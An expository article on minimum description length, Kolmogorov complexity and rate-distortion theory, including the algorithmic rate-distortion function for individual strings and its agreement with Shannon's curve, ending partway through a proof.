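# Description length as a measure of representational cost: minimum description length, Kolmogorov complexity and the simplicity bias in learning

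## Bits, programs and errors

The description length of an object is the number of bits (binary digits, each a 0 or a 1) in a code or program that specifies it, in a stated description language. Statisticians use it to choose between models of their data, and mathematicians use it to define randomness for a single sequence. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers suspect that human and artificial learners have a simplicity bias, a tendency to settle on hypotheses with short descriptions among those that fit about equally well, and description length gives them a way to measure it. Because much of what learners retain is inexact, a usable measure also has to cover representations that get some details wrong.

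*Harmonizing Program Induction with Rate-Distortion Theory* (Zhou, Nagy and Wu, 2024) simulates a learner that stores melodies, written in an alphabet of twelve notes, as small programs. The programs use instructions such as *up*, which climbs a given number of steps from a given note, and *rep*, which plays a given note a given number of times. The melody D, D♯, E, F, for example, starts on D and climbs three semitones.

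Storing the tune note by note means picking it out from 12 × 12 × 12 × 12 = 20,736 possible four-note tunes, which takes log₂ 20,736, or about 14.3 bits (3.6 bits a note). Storing the rule "go up three steps from D" takes fewer. In a toy language with four instructions, twelve notes and counts from one to eight, the instruction takes 2 bits, the starting note 3.6 and the count 3, for a total of 8.6 bits. The saving grows with the length of the climb. A climb of seven steps has eight notes and takes 28.7 bits to store note by note, while its rule still takes 8.6.

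Suppose the sixth note of the longer tune is a C instead of the G that the rule gives. An exact description then needs the rule and a correction, which takes 3 bits to specify which of the eight notes differs and 3.6 bits to specify the correct note. The total is about 15.2 bits, plus a little to mark that a correction follows. A listener who accepts one wrong note in eight may omit the correction and use only 8.6 bits. Dropping part of the rule also saves bits. When a program in Zhou and colleagues' simulation exceeds its length limit, the learner deletes terms from it and fills the gaps with guesses at playback, so it may play a climb of three notes as a climb of four. In the toy language, omitting the count saves 3 bits.

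### Code lengths and probabilities

The toy language treated every note as equally likely, but in real melodies some notes are more likely than others. Measuring description length when outcomes aren't equally likely requires a little coding theory.

A code gives every possible message its own string of bits, called a codeword. Messages usually follow one another, so the receiver has to be able to tell where each codeword ends. A prefix code guarantees this because no codeword is the beginning of another. Grünwald and Vitányi (2010), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the example of four messages with the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. The string 0111100 then splits in only one way, into 0, 111, 10 and 0. With the codewords 0, 10 and 01, the receiver could not tell whether 010 was 0 followed by 10 or 01 followed by 0.

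Short codewords are scarce. If 0 is a codeword, no other codeword may begin with 0, and half of all longer strings are gone. The codeword 10 uses up another quarter, and in general a codeword of length l uses up a share 2^(−l) of what there is. The shares cannot add up to more than the whole, so the lengths l₁, l₂, … of any prefix code satisfy

2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + … ≤ 1.

This is the Kraft inequality. Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies it, some prefix code has exactly those lengths. For the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so no fifth codeword can be added.

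The shares behave like probabilities. If each message has a known probability p, we can give it a codeword of length log₂(1/p), rounded up to a whole number. A prefix code with these lengths exists because the probabilities add up to one, so the lengths pass Kraft's test. A message of probability 1/2 gets a codeword of 1 bit, and one of probability 1/8 gets 3 bits. Conversely, any prefix code defines a probability 2^(−l) for each message, where l is the length of its codeword, though these probabilities may harmlessly add up to less than one. The rounding hardly matters, because encoding a long sequence as a single message adds at most one bit to the whole sequence. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* therefore drops the rounding and allows fractional code lengths, which is how a single note can have a code length of 3.6 bits.

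The correspondence between code length and probability is formal. A musician who gives a phrase a 3-bit codeword need not believe that the phrase occurs one time in eight. But a preference for short descriptions in some language is mathematically the same as a prior that gives those descriptions high probability, so an experiment that finds one also finds the other. Zhou and colleagues rely on this equivalence when they put a prior over programs and take −log p as a program's length.

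If the messages occur with the probabilities used to design the code, no other code is shorter on average, apart from the effect of rounding lengths to whole bits.

- The entropy of a random source X is the average cost of its outcomes under the best code, H(X) = Σ p log₂(1/p).
- The mutual information between X and Y is the average number of bits that knowing Y saves in describing X, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

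If four messages have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, their entropy is 1.75 bits per message, while a code that gives them all equal lengths needs 2 bits per message. Claude Shannon founded information theory, which this calculation comes from, in 1948.

### The shortest program

Entropy is a property of a source, not of any single message it emits. A source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most one bit, even if each message is a long novel. Andrei Kolmogorov found the probabilistic definition convincing for a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but thought it unclear how to apply it to the information in a novel, or in a translation relative to the original. In 1965 he added an algorithmic approach to the combinatorial and probabilistic ones then in use, in a paper available in English as Kolmogorov (1968), *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*.

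The algorithmic approach starts from a universal computer U, meaning one that can imitate any other computer if it receives a suitable program. Many different programs make U print a given object x and then halt. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the number of bits in the shortest of them:

K(x) = min { length of z : U(z) = x }.

In Grünwald and Vitányi's version, the programs form a prefix code, so Kraft's inequality applies and 2^(−K(x)) acts as a probability that is large for simple objects and small for complicated ones. They call the resulting distribution a rigorous form of Occam's razor, the maxim to prefer the simpler explanation.

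The program "print 01 five hundred times" produces 1,000 alternating bits, 010101 and so on. Writing the number 500 takes 9 bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed size. The program for a million alternating bits is about ten bits longer, because only the number changes.

A program can always reproduce a record of 1,000 fair coin flips by storing and printing it, which takes 1,000 bits plus some overhead. For nearly all records, no much shorter program exists. This is because there are 2^1000 possible records but fewer than 2^980 bit strings shorter than 980 bits, so fewer than one record in 2^20, or about one in a million, has a description that saves more than 20 bits. Grünwald adds that one must fix the description language before seeing the flips, because afterwards anyone can design a code in which the observed record has the codeword 1.

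Sequences whose regularity is only statistical fall between these extremes. If a coin lands heads one time in five, its entropy is about 0.72 bits a flip, and a typical record of 1,000 flips has a program of roughly 720 bits plus overhead. Entropy and program length nearly agree here. More generally, for any source whose probabilities a program can compute, the mean Kolmogorov complexity of the outcomes exceeds the entropy by at most a constant, which depends on how complicated the source is. An individual sequence, however, can have a much shorter program than its statistics suggest. The binary digits of π, for example, contain zeros and ones in about the same proportions as fair coin flips, but a fixed program can print as many digits as one likes, given only the number wanted.

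A coin-flip record therefore has about the highest complexity that a string of its length can have. The online notebook entry *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015) objects that this is perverse for something called "complexity", and suggests that K would serve better as a measure of randomness, if it could be calculated. The objection to the name is fair, but it does not much matter for measuring the length of a representation, since a coin-flip record really does take many bits to store without error.

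Ray Solomonoff reached the idea before Kolmogorov, in work on inductive inference from 1960 and 1964. He proposed that the best model of a sequence of data may be the shortest program that prints it. Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the same definition and published it later in the decade.

All three also proved the result that makes the definition respectable, the invariance theorem. The worry is obvious enough: a program in Java and a program in LISP that print the same sequence will have different lengths, so K seems to depend on a choice of programming language. But one can write, in LISP, a translator that turns any Java program into a LISP program. Put the translator in front of the shortest Java program for x and the result is a LISP description of x. Hence

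K_LISP(x) ≤ K_Java(x) + c,

where c is essentially the length of the translator and does not depend on x. A translator in the other direction gives the reverse inequality, so the two complexities differ by at most a constant, for every x at once. If the constant is 10,000 bits, it makes a difference of at most one per cent to an object with a complexity of a million bits. For a melody whose whole price is 8.6 bits the theorem guarantees nothing of interest, and Grünwald concedes the point for small samples in general; how much damage this does to claims about simplicity is a matter of dispute.

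Another difficulty is that K "can never, in the end, be calculated", as DeDeo writes in *Inspiring, Enigmatic, Incomplete*, a commentary on Kolmogorov's paper. This is a theorem, so faster computers would not help. The notebook entry *Algorithmic Information Theory* gives a short proof, due to Nohre, which runs roughly as follows.

Suppose that a program P, a million bits long, computes K(x) for every x. We could then build a larger program V that goes through all strings in order of length, runs P on each, and prints the first string whose complexity exceeds two million. Such a string exists, because there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many programs of up to two million bits. V consists of P, a short loop and the number two million, which takes 21 bits to write. So V is barely longer than a million bits, yet it prints a string that no program of two million bits or fewer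 can print. This is a contradiction, so P cannot exist. The same argument rules out a longer P if we use a larger threshold.

One can still approach K(x) from above. The search starts with a program that prints x verbatim, then runs all shorter programs, a few steps of each in turn, and records the length of any that halts with x as its output. The shortest length found so far never rises, and it eventually reaches K(x). But there is no general way to tell when it has, because a shorter program may still be running and there is no general way to know whether it will halt.

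For any real file compressor, the size of the compressed file plus the length of the decompressor is likewise only an upper bound on K. Grünwald and Vitányi warn that, in general, no approximation of K comes with a practically useful guarantee of closeness. A large reduction in size therefore proves that a file contains regularity, but a failure to compress it doesn't prove that it has none. For example, an ordinary compressor can't exploit the regularity in the digits of π, even though a short program can generate them.

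Statisticians avoid the problem by using weaker description languages, in which they can always compute the shortest description. Wallace began this work with Boulton in 1968, under the name minimum message length, without knowing of Kolmogorov complexity. Jorma Rissanen, inspired by Kolmogorov's paper, introduced the minimum description length (MDL) principle in 1978. Under MDL, one chooses the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description of the data.

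### What errors save

So far every description has had to reproduce its object exactly. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the 1948 paper that founded information theory, Shannon described the fundamental problem of communication as reproducing a message "either exactly or approximately". In 1959 he proved the coding theorem that determines how many bits can be saved by allowing a given level of error.

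Distortion measures how far a reconstruction is from the original. For strings of symbols, the usual measure is Hamming distortion, the fraction of positions at which the two differ. The eight-note melody with one wrong note has a Hamming distortion of 1/8. The rate is the number of bits used for the representation, usually stated per symbol for a long sequence.

Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, describes a code that takes the flips of a fair coin two at a time and keeps only the first of each pair. The decoder repeats that flip, so 01 is decoded as 00 and 10 as 11. The rate is half a bit per flip. The first flip of each pair is always right and the second is wrong half the time, so the average distortion, the expected fraction of flips decoded wrongly, is a quarter. No code that uses one bit for each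 block of two flips achieves a lower average distortion.

Longer blocks do much better, and Shannon found the limit. Write X for the source and X̂ for the reconstruction. The Shannon rate-distortion function is

R(D) = min I(X;X̂),

where the minimum runs over all ways, random ones included, of producing X̂ from X with an expected distortion of at most D. The reason for minimising is that every bit of information X̂ carries about X is a bit that somebody had to store or send. The cheapest acceptable reconstruction is the one that reveals as little about the original as the tolerance for error allows. By Shannon's theorem, codes for long enough blocks come as close to R(D) as one likes, and no code of any length goes below it.

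For a fair coin the minimum has a simple form, and Krishnamachari derives it in a few steps. The mutual information is H(X) − H(X|X̂), and H(X) is 1 bit whatever the code. Someone who has seen the reconstructed flip is uncertain about only one thing, namely whether this flip is one of the wrong ones. Wrong flips make up at most a share D of the total, so for D up to 1/2 this uncertainty is at most H(D) = D log₂(1/D) + (1 − D) log₂(1/(1 − D)), the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D. The rate therefore cannot fall below 1 − H(D). It reaches that value when the errors fall independently of what the reconstruction shows, and so

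R(D) = 1 − H(D), for D between 0 and 1/2.

At D = 0.11 the entropy H(D) is almost exactly one half, so allowing 11% of the bits to be wrong halves the rate. The two-flip code gets 25% of the bits wrong at that rate.

Counting shows roughly where the gain comes from. For any sequence of 1,000 flips, about 2^500 others differ from it in at most 110 places. About 2^500 well-spread reconstructions are therefore enough to have one that close to almost every one of the 2^1000 possible records, and naming one out of 2^500 takes 500 bits.

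Allowing the first few errors saves the most bits. Raising the allowed error rate from 0 to 1% saves about 0.08 bits per flip, while raising it from 24% to 25% saves only about 0.016. At 50%, no bits are needed, since a decoder that receives nothing can guess that well.

These figures are limits, and codes for short blocks fall well short of them. For a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, Krishnamachari works out the best code with four codewords for blocks of three flips. It uses 0.667 bits per flip at a distortion of about 8%, where the limit is 0.475. R(D) also assumes a source with known probabilities and averages over everything the source might emit. A learner who has heard one tune has no such source, and measuring the rate by the length of a program removes the need for one.

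## The shortest program that is nearly right

Let x be a string of n bits, and let d(x,y) be the distortion between x and a reconstruction y. Vereshchagin and Vitányi (2010), in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov Complexity*, study the function

r_x(δ) = min { C(y) : d(x,y) ≤ δ },

which is the algorithmic rate-distortion function of x. Here C is the plain version of Kolmogorov complexity, in which programs need not form a prefix code. (It differs from K by an amount of order log n, which is too little to matter below.) Among all the strings within δ of x, one takes the string with the shortest program, and the length of that program is the price of x at distortion δ. The inverse function,

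d_x(r) = min { d(x,y) : C(y) ≤ r },

gives the least distortion that r bits can buy. The idea comes from Yang and Shen, whom Vereshchagin and Vitányi credit in *On Algorithmic Rate-Distortion Function*.

Under Hamming distortion, the curve starts at r_x(0) = C(x), because the only string at distance 0 from x is x itself. The function r_x therefore extends Kolmogorov complexity to reconstructions with errors. At the other end of the curve, r_x(1/2) = O(log n), because every string agrees in at least half its places with either 000…0 or 111…1, and a program for either of these has to contain little more than the number n. Here O(log n) means at most a constant times log n, with the same constant for all strings. For a million bits, log n is about 20. The eight-note melody gave two points on such a curve in a toy language, 15.2 bits for the exact melody and 8.6 bits with one wrong note allowed.

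Shannon's R(D) is defined for a source, but r_x depends only on the string, a distortion measure and a universal computer. For the first million binary digits of π, the natural statistical model is a fair coin, which gives an R(D) of a million bits for an exact copy and half a million for a copy with 11% errors. But at every level of distortion, r_x is at most the length of the short program that prints the digits exactly.

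In an extended abstract, *On Lossy Compression*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi take this complaint further. They write that Shannon's curve describes an average and, in the worst case, fits none of the individual strings. They add that music, pictures and text have curves quite unlike Shannon's. This second claim is too strong, because the Shannon curve they draw for comparison is for a source of fair coin flips, and a better statistical model of music would have a curve closer to those of real tunes. But someone has to supply that model, and the algorithmic definition doesn't need one.

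### Balls of possible originals

For a given tolerance δ, a reconstruction y can stand in for any string within δ of it. Vereshchagin and Vitányi call the set of these strings a distortion ball,

B(y,δ) = { x : d(x,y) ≤ δ }.

Sending y to someone who knows δ amounts to sending the ball. The receiver can list the ball from its centre, and anyone with the list can search for a centre that produces it. A ball with 2^l members leaves l bits of x unspecified, since it takes l more bits to say which member x is. This gives a common scale for very different kinds of error, and on that scale Vereshchagin and Vitányi define the canonical rate-distortion function

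g_x(l) = min { C(B) : B contains x and has at most 2^l members }.

C(B) is the length of the shortest program that prints all the members of B and then halts. If the program did not have to halt, a much shorter one might do, but nobody reading its output could tell when the list was complete.

They work with three measures of distortion.

- Under Hamming distortion, the measure used so far, y is another string of n bits.
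- Under list distortion, y is a finite set that contains x, and the distortion is the logarithm of its size. The ball is then the set itself, so r_x and g_x are essentially the same function. Kolmogorov had proposed the corresponding distortion-rate function in 1974, under the name of structure function.
- Under Euclidean distortion, x and y are binary fractions between 0 and 1 and the distortion is |x − y|. The balls are intervals. Knowing x to within 2^(−k) is about the same as knowing its first k bits, so the price at that distortion is about the complexity of those k bits.

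For Hamming distortion, a ball of radius δ has about 2^(nH(δ)) members, to within a factor of order √n, where H is the entropy function from Shannon's coin formula. Hence

r_x(δ) = g_x(nH(δ)) + O(log n), for δ between 0 and 1/2.

The two functions are the same curve plotted on differently scaled axes. A distortion of 0.11 corresponds to l = 0.5n, 1/6 to 0.65n, 1/3 to 0.92n and 1/2 to n.

### Which curves can occur

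The function g_x never rises as l grows, because a larger size limit only adds balls to choose from. It also can't fall much faster than one bit for each unit of l. Suppose the simplest ball containing x with 2^m members takes k bits to describe, and we want a smaller one with 2^l members. We can cover the large ball with small ones and name one that contains x. If about 2^(m−l) small balls are enough, naming it takes m − l bits, so describing the smaller ball takes at most k + m − l + O(log n) bits.

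Lists and intervals are trivial to cover because one can cut them into pieces, but Hamming balls overlap and can't be cut into smaller balls this way. Vereshchagin and Vitányi place the small balls at random, with their centres at suitable distances from the centre of the large one. They show that 2^(m−l) balls times a polynomial factor almost certainly cover the large ball, and this factor adds only O(log n) bits to a name. They found it hard to believe that the result was new, but neither a literature search nor the experts they consulted turned up a reference.

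Two consequences follow, each up to an error of O(log n):

C(x) − l ≤ g_x(l) ≤ n − l.

The left-hand inequality holds because a ball and the l bits that pick x out of it together describe x completely, and no complete description is shorter than C(x). The right-hand inequality comes from covering the whole space of n-bit strings. For a record of fair coin flips, C(x) is about n, so the two bounds meet at g_x(l) = n − l. In the Hamming scale this is r_x(δ) = n(1 − H(δ)), which is Shannon's curve for the fair coin, obtained here for a single record. A similar agreement holds on average for many other sources. When C(x) is well below n, the bounds are far apart.

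Theorem 1 of Vereshchagin and Vitányi determines what can happen inside the band. Call a curve g admissible if g(n) = 0 and if each step from l down to l − 1 either leaves g unchanged or raises it by exactly one. Then

- for every string x of length n, g_x is within O(log n) of some admissible curve;
- for every admissible curve g, there is a string x of length n with g_x(l) = g(l) + O(√(n log n)) at every l.

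So nearly every curve that never rises, and never falls by more than one bit per step, is the curve of some string. The result holds for all three distortion measures and for any other that meets some mild conditions and a more demanding one, the covering property.

Under Euclidean distortion, the length of the shortest program that approximates a string to a given precision is the complexity of the string's leading bits. We can therefore build a string with a chosen curve by writing its bits from left to right, tossing a coin for each bit where the complexity should rise and writing 0 where it should stay level. For example, if the first and last thirds of an n-bit number are random and the middle third is all zeros, its curve is flat in the middle. Rounding off the last third saves n/3 bits, and rounding off the zeros as well saves nothing more.

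This construction also shows how an error of size √(n log n) can arise. A program for the string must specify which places hold coin flips, and for an irregular curve that information could itself be very long. We can shorten it by cutting the string into blocks of √(n log n) places and putting all the coin flips in a block at its beginning. The program then needs only the number of coin flips in each block, which takes about log n bits. There are √(n / log n) blocks, so these numbers take √(n log n) bits in all. Within a block, the curve strays from its target by at most the block's length, which is also √(n log n).

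Hamming distortion needs a more complicated argument because errors can fall anywhere in the string. The general proof uses checkpoints along the target curve and requires a string x that satisfies two conditions at each one. No ball of the given size that contains x may have complexity much below the target, and at least one such ball must have complexity about equal to it.

The first demand rules out every string in a "forbidden" ball, one with too short a description for its size. Few balls have such short descriptions, and a count shows that together they contain only a tiny share of all n-bit strings. For the second demand, an algorithm keeps one candidate ball for each checkpoint and makes sure that the candidates share some strings outside the forbidden balls found so far. It finds the forbidden balls one at a time, as programs halt, and replaces some candidates when the forbidden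 balls cover too many of the shared strings. The algorithm never halts, but at some unknown moment the last forbidden ball appears and the candidates stop changing. The candidate at a checkpoint with target g changes at most about 2^g times, up to a factor that the error term absorbs. The number of changes is therefore enough to specify the final candidate, and it takes about g bits to write down, as the second demand requires.

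Not every curve can be matched exactly. About 2^n/√n admissible curves start at n/2, but at most about 2^(n/2) strings have a complexity of n/2, so many curves have to share a string. For list distortion, *On Lossy Compression* gives a tighter error of O(log n) plus the complexity of the curve. For a million bits, √(n log n) is about 4,500, less than half a per cent of the length, though the theorem does not specify the constant in front of it. For 1,000 bits it is 100, a tenth of the length, so the theorem is not useful for a string as short as a melody.

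### A string with a flat stretch

Vereshchagin and Vitányi illustrate the theorem with one admissible curve, for Hamming distortion. It starts at n(1 + H(1/6) − H(1/3)), or about 0.73n, and falls as steeply as the rules permit until the distortion reaches 1/6. From there to distortion 1/3 it stays level at n(1 − H(1/3)), or about 0.08n. Then it falls again and reaches zero at distortion 1/2. (The formula printed for the level stretch has a superfluous H(1/6) in it, which would make the curve jump up to 0.73n. The discussion after it has the right value.)

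Leaving out the error terms, the prices in bits per symbol compare with those of a coin-flip record as follows.

| Share of wrong bits allowed | String with the flat stretch | Record of fair coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| 1/6 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 1/4 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 1/3 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

If this string is a million bits long, describing it exactly takes about 730,000 bits, and describing a copy with one bit in six wrong takes about 82,000. Allowing twice as many errors shortens the description very little. But even the best description slightly shorter than 82,000 bits gets a third of the string's bits wrong, and lengthening it slightly would halve the errors.

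Shannon's rate-distortion function R(D) is convex, so each equal increase in the allowed error saves at most as many bits as the one before, and once the curve is level it stays level. The curve for a single string, however, can stay level over a long range of allowed error and then fall again.

Strings of this kind arise from error-correcting codes, which are sets of strings (codewords) that differ from one another in enough places that a receiver can recover a codeword after some of its bits have changed. *Algorithmic statistics revisited* (2015) gives the easiest case. If any two codewords differ in at least d places, then a string that differs from a codeword in fewer than d/2 places determines that codeword. Adding a fixed decoder to a program for the inexact string produces a program for the codeword. The inexact string's program therefore can't be much shorter than the codeword's own,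 so the curve of a typical codeword is level from the start.

Codes in which a nearby string determines the codeword uniquely cannot keep the curve level as far as distortion 1/3. Among any three strings, some two differ in at most two thirds of their places, and a string halfway between those two is within a third of both. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic Statistics*, use a weaker property, that no ball of the given radius contains more than n codewords. If y is close to a codeword c, then y and a number between 1 and n identify c, so C(y) is at least C(c) − O(log n). A random selection of strings can have this property even when its size is 2^n divided by the size of a ball, which for radius 1/3 is about 2^(0.08n) codewords. A program can find such a code by exhaustive search, so the code takes only O(log n) bits to describe. A typical codeword therefore has complexity of about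 0.08n bits.

Flipping a random sixth of the bits in a typical codeword c gives a string x. There are about 2^(0.65n) ways to choose the flips, and they add about 0.65n bits to the complexity of c. This follows from an argument that Kozachinskiy and Vereshchagin (2026) use for a related purpose in *Maximal Kolmogorov Complexity in a Hamming Ball*. Only a few codewords lie near x, so x and O(log n) extra bits are enough to identify c and therefore the flips. Hence C(x) is about 0.08n + 0.65n = 0.73n.

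At distortion 1/6 the codeword is an acceptable reconstruction, and it takes 0.08n bits to describe. A counting argument shows that no reconstruction with distortion between 1/6 and 1/3 has a shorter description. There are about 2^(0.73n) corrupted codewords. A ball of radius 1/3 fills a fraction 2^(−0.08n) of the space, so if the code is evenly spread, as a random one is, the ball contains about 2^(0.65n) of them. Anyone who has a string y within distortion 1/3 of x therefore needs at most 0.65n more bits to identify x. Since x takes 0.73n bits to describe, y must take at least 0.08n. The limits on the curve's steepness then determine the rest of it.

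The code matters here, because noise does not always raise a string's complexity by the full number of bits needed to describe the noise. Posobin and Shen (2018), in *Random noise increases Kolmogorov complexity and Hausdorff dimension*, prove that random changes to a string of complexity 0.5n very probably make it more complex, but in their example the guaranteed rise is only to 0.501n. Kozachinskiy and Vereshchagin determine, for a string of given complexity, how complex the most complex string within a given distance can be. Codewords are one extreme. At the other extreme are strings such as a typical one with 1% ones, which also takes about 0.08n bits to describe. Flipping a sixth of its bits gives a string with at most about 18% ones, and any such string can be described in at most 0.67n bits. The noise and the original ones are partly interchangeable, so a description of the result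 doesn't have to distinguish them.

### Reconstructions that share little with the original

Shannon measures the rate by mutual information, while r_x measures it by program length. For a single string these could conceivably lead to different curves. The algorithmic counterpart of mutual information is

I(x:y) = C(y) − C(y|x),

where C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when it receives x as an input. It is the number of bits that having x saves in describing y, and it can be far smaller than C(y).

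Suppose x is a record of n coin flips and y is a copy in which a quarter of the bits, chosen at random, are wrong. Then y also looks like a record of coin flips, and describing it takes about n bits. Describing y given x only requires specifying which bits are wrong, which takes nH(1/4), or 0.81n bits. So of the n bits needed to store y, only 0.19n are information about x, and the rest describe errors.

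Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove (Theorem 2) that for every string x and every reconstruction y, there is a reconstruction at least as accurate as y whose complexity is at most I(x:y) + O(log n). In the coin-flip example, some string agrees with x in three quarters of its places and has complexity of only about 0.19n bits, which is also Shannon's limit n(1 − H(1/4)).

The proof relies on the fact that a reconstruction with many irrelevant bits must have many alternatives. Let B be the ball around y, with complexity k. Given x, a program can list all balls that contain x, have complexity at most k, and are the same size as B (to the nearest power of two). B is on this list, so its position identifies it. If the shortest description of B given x takes m bits, the list must therefore contain about 2^m balls or more.

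There are at most about 2^k balls of that size with complexity at most k. If we keep each one with a probability of roughly n/2^m, a string that lay in 2^m balls will almost certainly lie in at least one of those that remain. Only about 2^(k−m) balls remain, up to a polynomial factor, so naming one takes about k − m bits, which is the shared information I(x:B).

Carrying this out takes more care, because the balls appear one by one as programs halt, and nobody knows which will be the last. Vereshchagin and Vitányi treat it as a game in which Alice produces sets and Bob, after each of her moves, may mark some of the sets produced so far. Bob must ensure that every string that belongs to 2^m of Alice's sets is in a marked one. They give an explicit strategy for Bob that marks few enough sets.

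A reconstruction of x can't share more information with x than the reconstruction itself contains, apart from a small error. Together with Theorem 2, this means that minimising shared information and minimising program length give the same curve up to O(log n). A learner who stores the shortest adequate program therefore loses almost nothing by minimising program length instead of shared information. The theorem shows that a short program exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

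### What no algorithm can compute

The search that approaches K from above also approaches r_x(δ) from above if it accepts any output within δ of x. It has the same limitation, and no algorithm computes r_x, d_x or g_x for every string.

Lower bounds are even harder to obtain. Ishkuvatov and Musatov (2019) recall that any computable lower bound on C stays below some fixed constant, however complex the string. They also prove that if an algorithm may miss by a certain margin and fail on some inputs, the amount of failure can't be smaller than an inverse exponential function of the margin.

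This matters for flat stretches because each one implies a lower bound on program length. If the curve of x is level between 1/6 and 1/3, no program shorter than the shortest one that gets within 1/6 of x can print anything within 1/3 of it. For the corrupted codeword, this bound follows from how the string was made, but only for a typical choice of codeword and flips. Someone who receives the same string without its history has no general method of confirming the bound.

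Replacing C with the output length of a real compressor gives a computable length for each candidate, but there are still too many candidates to check. For a string of 1,000 bits, more than 2^600 others lie within distortion 1/6, so in practice a search can cover only a small fraction of them. A flat stretch in the resulting curve may reflect a property of the string, or it may mean that the search or the compressor missed a shorter description.

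## When program length agrees with Shannon's curve

The curve of a single string can have almost any shape. But if a long enough string comes from a random source with steady statistics, its curve almost certainly lies close to Shannon's R(D). For fair coin flips, the easiest case, a short proof gives actual numbers.

### A thousand coin flips

For a typical record of n fair flips, the general bounds on g_x give r_x(δ) ≈ n(1 − H(δ)), which is Shannon's curve. For 1,000 flips with 110 errors allowed, this is about 500 bits, and a direct count shows how close the estimate is.

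A ball of radius 110 contains about 2^495.5 records. There are fewer than 2^484 programs shorter than 484 bits, and each prints at most one reconstruction, so they cover fewer than 2^979.5 of the 2^1000 records, which is less than one in a million. All other records need a program of at least 484 bits.

For the upper bound, if 2^514 balls of this radius are placed at random, the expected number of records left uncovered is below one, so some choice of centres covers every record. A program containing the numbers 1,000 and 110 can find the first such choice by exhaustive search, and 514 more bits specify which centre to print. So r_x(0.11) is at most 514 bits plus the length of the search program.

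The lower bound holds in every programming language, because no language has more than 2^484 programs that short, but some records are exceptions, such as a run of 1,000 zeros. The upper bound holds for every record, but its value depends on how long the search program is in the chosen language.

### Sources with steady statistics

Yang and Shen (1993) proved in *Distortion program-size complexity with respect to a fidelity criterion and rate-distortion function* that the algorithmic rate-distortion function is equivalent to Shannon's, much as ordinary Kolmogorov complexity is equivalent to entropy.

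A theorem in Muramatsu and Kanaya's *Complexity at Fixed Distortion Level and Rate-Distortion Function* (1996, first published in 1994) covers every stationary ergodic source. A source is stationary if its probabilities do not depend on when you start listening. It is ergodic if, roughly, every pattern appears in a single endless record with a frequency equal to its probability. Independent coin flips meet both conditions, and so do many sources with memory, such as a random melody in which the probabilities for each note depend on the last few notes.

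The theorem is not restricted to program length. Muramatsu and Kanaya allow any measure L of the length of a string that has two properties. The lengths must satisfy the Kraft inequality, and for every stationary ergodic source, L must use no more bits per symbol in the long run than the source's entropy per symbol. Kolmogorov complexity in its prefix version qualifies, and so does the output length of the Lempel–Ziv compressor, which replaces repeated phrases by references to earlier ones. If L_D(x) is the smallest L among all reconstructions within distortion D of x, then with probability one

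L_D(x)/n → R(D) as n grows.

For example, if a coin lands heads one time in five and 11% errors are acceptable, the limit is about 0.22 bits per flip. The source's probabilities need not be known or even computable.

The lower bound uses only the Kraft inequality. Kieffer showed that if a prefix code keeps every reconstruction within distortion D, then with probability one it uses at least R(D) bits per symbol in the long run. Choosing the reconstruction with the smallest L gives such a code.

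For the upper bound, Muramatsu and Kanaya use a fixed rule that computes each reconstructed symbol from a window of source symbols around it. Some such rule has an average distortion slightly below D and an output entropy barely above R(D). Its output is stationary and ergodic, like the source, so in almost every record the share of errors eventually settles below D, and L compresses the output to about its entropy.

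Lempel–Ziv, an ordinary compressor, also agrees with Shannon's curve in the long run, provided that someone can search all acceptable reconstructions for the one that compresses best. This agreement is therefore not unique to shortest programs.

In *Complexity Distortion Theory*, Sow and Eleftheriadis (1997) reached the same equivalence for stationary ergodic sources. Their longer paper with the same title (Sow and Eleftheriadis, 2003) describes the model as Shannon's communication system with a universal Turing machine in place of the decoder. Vereshchagin and Vitányi summarise this line of work as dealing with independent draws from one distribution, but these theorems cover a broader class of sources.

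Program length and Shannon's curve can disagree when the source is not ergodic. Suppose someone tosses a coin once and, depending on the result, transmits either zeros forever or fair coin flips forever. This mixed source is stationary but not ergodic, since no single record shows both kinds of behaviour. Under Shannon's definition, its rate at distortion 1/4 is zero, because a receiver who gets no bits and always guesses zero makes no errors in one case and 50% errors in the other, which averages 25%. But describing a record of n fair flips at distortion 1/4 takes a program of 0.19n bits, while a record of zeros needs almost none. Neither the program length for the fair flips nor the average over the two cases matches Shannon's rate of zero.

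### A computable source and a fixed length

The results so far concern limits. Theorem 4 of Vereshchagin and Vitányi compares the two curves at a fixed length n, for any source that gives each n-bit string a rational probability. The symbols may depend on one another in any way. On Shannon's side stands r^n(δ), the logarithm of the smallest number of reconstructions with which a code can keep the average distortion at or below δ. Writing E for the average over the source, the theorem is

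E r_x(δ) − Δ₁ ≤ r^n(δ) ≤ min { E r_x(δ) + Δ₂, max r_x(δ) },

where the maximum runs over all n-bit strings.

- Δ₁ is, up to a constant factor, the number of bits needed to describe δ, n, the curve r^n and the source's table of probabilities.
- Δ₂ = H(L) − H(S). To define S, give each string x the reconstruction within δ that has the shortest program. S is the distribution of these reconstructions when the source supplies x, and L is a uniform distribution over reconstructions.

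The proof of the left-hand inequality starts from the best code in Shannon's sense. A program that contains a description of the source can find this code by exhaustive search and number its reconstructions. It needs r^n(δ) further bits to print E(x), the reconstruction that the code assigns to x, so C(E(x)) is at most r^n(δ) + Δ₁. The proof continues with the claim that r_x(δ) ≤ C(E(x)) by definition, and takes the average.

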